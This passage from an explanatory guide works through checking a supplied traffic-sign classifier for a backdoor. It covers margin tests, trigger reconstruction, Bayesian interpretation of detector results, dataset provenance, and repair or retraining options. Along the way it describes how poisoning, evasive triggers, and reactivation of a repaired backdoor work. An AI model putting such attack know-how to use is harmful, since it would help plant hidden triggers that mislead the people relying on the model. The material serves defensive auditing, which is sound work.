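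The maximum-margin test comes next because it needs no images. For nine classes, the largest margins average 10.6, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The largest margin for "speed limit" is 17.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.001 and makes it the suspect class. However, uneven class sizes in the training set could also produce an unusually large margin, and the company cannot check those sizes.

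Trigger reconstruction is slower. The examiner runs it on 250 images, 25 from each class, and keeps the rest for later. The ten masks, one per class, have a median size of 70.5 and a median absolute deviation of 7. The mask for "speed limit" has a size of only 17, which gives it an anomaly index of (70.5 − 17)/(1.4826 × 7), or 5.2. Its reconstructed pattern is a yellow blotch about four pixels wide.

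The examiner tests the pattern on fresh images by adding the blotch to the other 250. The model labels 214 (95%) of the 225 images that do not show speed-limit signs as "speed limit". For these 225 images, the average noise entropy W is 0.31 without the blotch and 0.02 with it.

| Reading | If the model has a backdoor | If it has a natural trigger | If it is only overfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 99.8% in training, 96.4% on clean images | Neither expected nor surprising | Neither expected nor surprising | Expected |
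| One class with a very large margin | Expected | Possible | Unlikely, unless one class is much more overfitted than the rest |
| One very small mask | Expected | Expected | Possible when the search has few images |
| Pattern works on 95% of fresh images | Expected | Possible | Very unlikely |
| W falls from 0.31 to 0.02 | Expected | Expected | Very unlikely |

The last two readings make overfitting a poor explanation for the blotch, although the model may also be overfitted. None of the five tests distinguishes a backdoor from a natural trigger.

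If the search had found no unusual mask, the examiner would have had no pattern to use in the last two tests. The model might still have had a backdoor, such as one triggered by warping the image or one designed to evade the search. In the survey by Abad and colleagues, researchers had considered an attacker who adapts to the defence for only about 58% of the defences.

### What a positive result is worth

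Suppose 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, and a test flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean models. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is therefore 90/1,080, or about 8%.

If the two tests make their errors independently, a second test with the same error rates raises the probability of a backdoor to 45%, because it flags 81 of the 90 backdoored models and 99 of the 990 clean ones.

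Tests that rely on the same property tend to give the same wrong results. The margin test and trigger reconstruction both respond to any pattern that strongly favours one class, so a natural trigger can set off both. Suppose that, among the models flagged by the first test, the second flags 95% of the backdoored ones and 60% of the clean ones. The probability that a model is backdoored after two positive results is then only 13%.

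| Share of models with a backdoor | One positive result | Two, with independent errors | Two, with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 45% | 13% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 99% | 93% |

The bottom row matches the first four rounds of TrojAI, in which half the models had a backdoor, according to Reese and colleagues. If a detector calibrated on such a collection gives a model a 90% chance of being backdoored, the chance is about 8% for a buyer who expects 1 in 100 models to have a backdoor. Reese and colleagues also found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, which makes sense if different designs make different mistakes. But the benefit of combining detectors varied on new models.

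Nobody knows what share of models are backdoored, so a buyer should repeat the calculation with several assumed shares. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. Its documented cases are a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware classification service, all of which kept learning from new data after release. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites reports that attackers are already poisoning training data, but gives no rate.

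For the traffic-sign model, the examiner can also ask what causes the false alarms. Suppose trigger reconstruction is the test that flagged 90 backdoored and 990 clean models, and that half of those clean models have natural triggers while the other half have only fragile boundaries. If the fresh images and the noise test rule out all the fragile boundaries and none of the backdoors, 90 backdoored and 495 clean models remain, so the probability of a backdoor is 15%. The margin result adds little, since a natural trigger could explain it too. These shares are guesses, but a backdoor becomes the likelier explanation only if fewer than about 1 clean model in 100 has a natural trigger this strong.

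### With a reference model or the training set

A reference model trained on data the attacker could not have altered helps show where the pattern came from. Suppose planted patterns fail on such a model 95% of the time and natural ones 20% of the time. If the blotch fails, about 86 of the 90 backdoored models and 99 of the 495 clean ones remain, so the probability of a backdoor rises from 15% to 46%.

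The examiner can also compare the suspect classifier's margins and mask sizes with the ordinary values from a reference model. With many reference models, the examiner could start with a fast last-layer detector. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that comparisons are invalid if someone has also compromised the reference data.

A company without trusted training data may still be able to train "student" models to imitate the suspect one. A statistical test can then detect differences between a poisoned model and its students. Reese and colleagues describe this approach as one of TrojAI's most successful when data are scarce.

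If the supplier hands over the training set, the examiner should start by running a method such as confusion training on it and looking at the flagged images. Suppose 120 images contain a yellow square, and 117 of them show other signs but are labelled "speed limit". Accidental labelling mistakes would hardly ever share one pattern and one wrong class, so this would be almost conclusive evidence of poisoning.

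Yellow squares on correctly labelled speed-limit signs would be harder to interpret, because they might be maintenance stickers or a clean-label attack. Good records could help to tell which. The NSA recommends keeping a cryptographically signed log of every change to a dataset, which lets people add entries but not delete them. If someone added the squares after the images were collected, the log should show who did it.

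The model could still have a backdoor even if the company finds no suspicious images. The supplier may have removed them from the company's copy of the data, or someone may have edited the weights. The company can retrain a network on the supplied data and test the blotch on it. If the blotch works on the supplier's model but not on the retrained one, the supplied data probably do not explain the blotch's effect.

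The Australian Cyber Security Centre also describes reproducible builds, in which a developer releases a model's components with instructions so that users can rebuild it and compare checksums. This works only if training gives exactly the same weights each time, and NIST notes that the randomness in machine learning makes verification harder. Having the supplier keep the training set is still worthwhile, because if an attack is discovered later, investigators can use the set to trace it to the images that caused it.

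### Reject, repair or retrain

Rejecting the model is the simplest choice, and the company has good reason to do it even at 15%, since strangers could exploit a natural trigger too. But rejecting it doesn't fix other models the company has already built from it. The NSA advises organisations to keep track of which models were built from which. The replacement may also have the same natural trigger.

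Repairing the model lets the company keep using it. Suppose the company retrains it briefly on clean images, and the blotch then works on only 3% of fresh images. The attacker's real trigger may still work better, because the blotch is only a reconstruction of it. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) also warns that a low attack success rate after repair does not mean the backdoor's features are gone. It describes an attack that reactivates them using only queries to the repaired model. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

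Repairs can also damage a model. Abad and colleagues tried several on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% of the training images poisoned, averaging the results over attacks and network types. After a repair method called NAD, the attack success rate was still 32%, and clean accuracy was 65%. Another method, I-BAU, reduced the attack success rate to 25%, but clean accuracy was only 39%. Clean accuracy was about as low when I-BAU was used on models with no backdoor. These tests used default settings, and careful tuning might give better results.

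The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists pruning, compression and fine-tuning as ways to reduce some kinds of poisoning. But compression can also activate a dormant backdoor, so a company that plans to compress its model should test the compressed version too.

Retraining from random weights removes anything the supplier's weights contained. But 500 images are far too few, so the company would have to collect or download more. Some public collections are only lists of web addresses, and NIST describes how an attacker could buy some of the domains and replace the images. If the publisher provides hashes of the original images, the company can detect replacements, but not images that were already poisoned when the publisher computed the hashes.

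The company can also limit the effect of poisoned images by splitting the training set into separate parts, training a network on each, and combining their predictions by vote. With 51 parts, ten poisoned images can affect at most ten networks, so at least 41 are trained without them. An attacker with 250 poisoned images could affect every network, and each network is likely to be less accurate because it learns from so little data. A natural trigger would probably still work, since every network can learn it from its own part.
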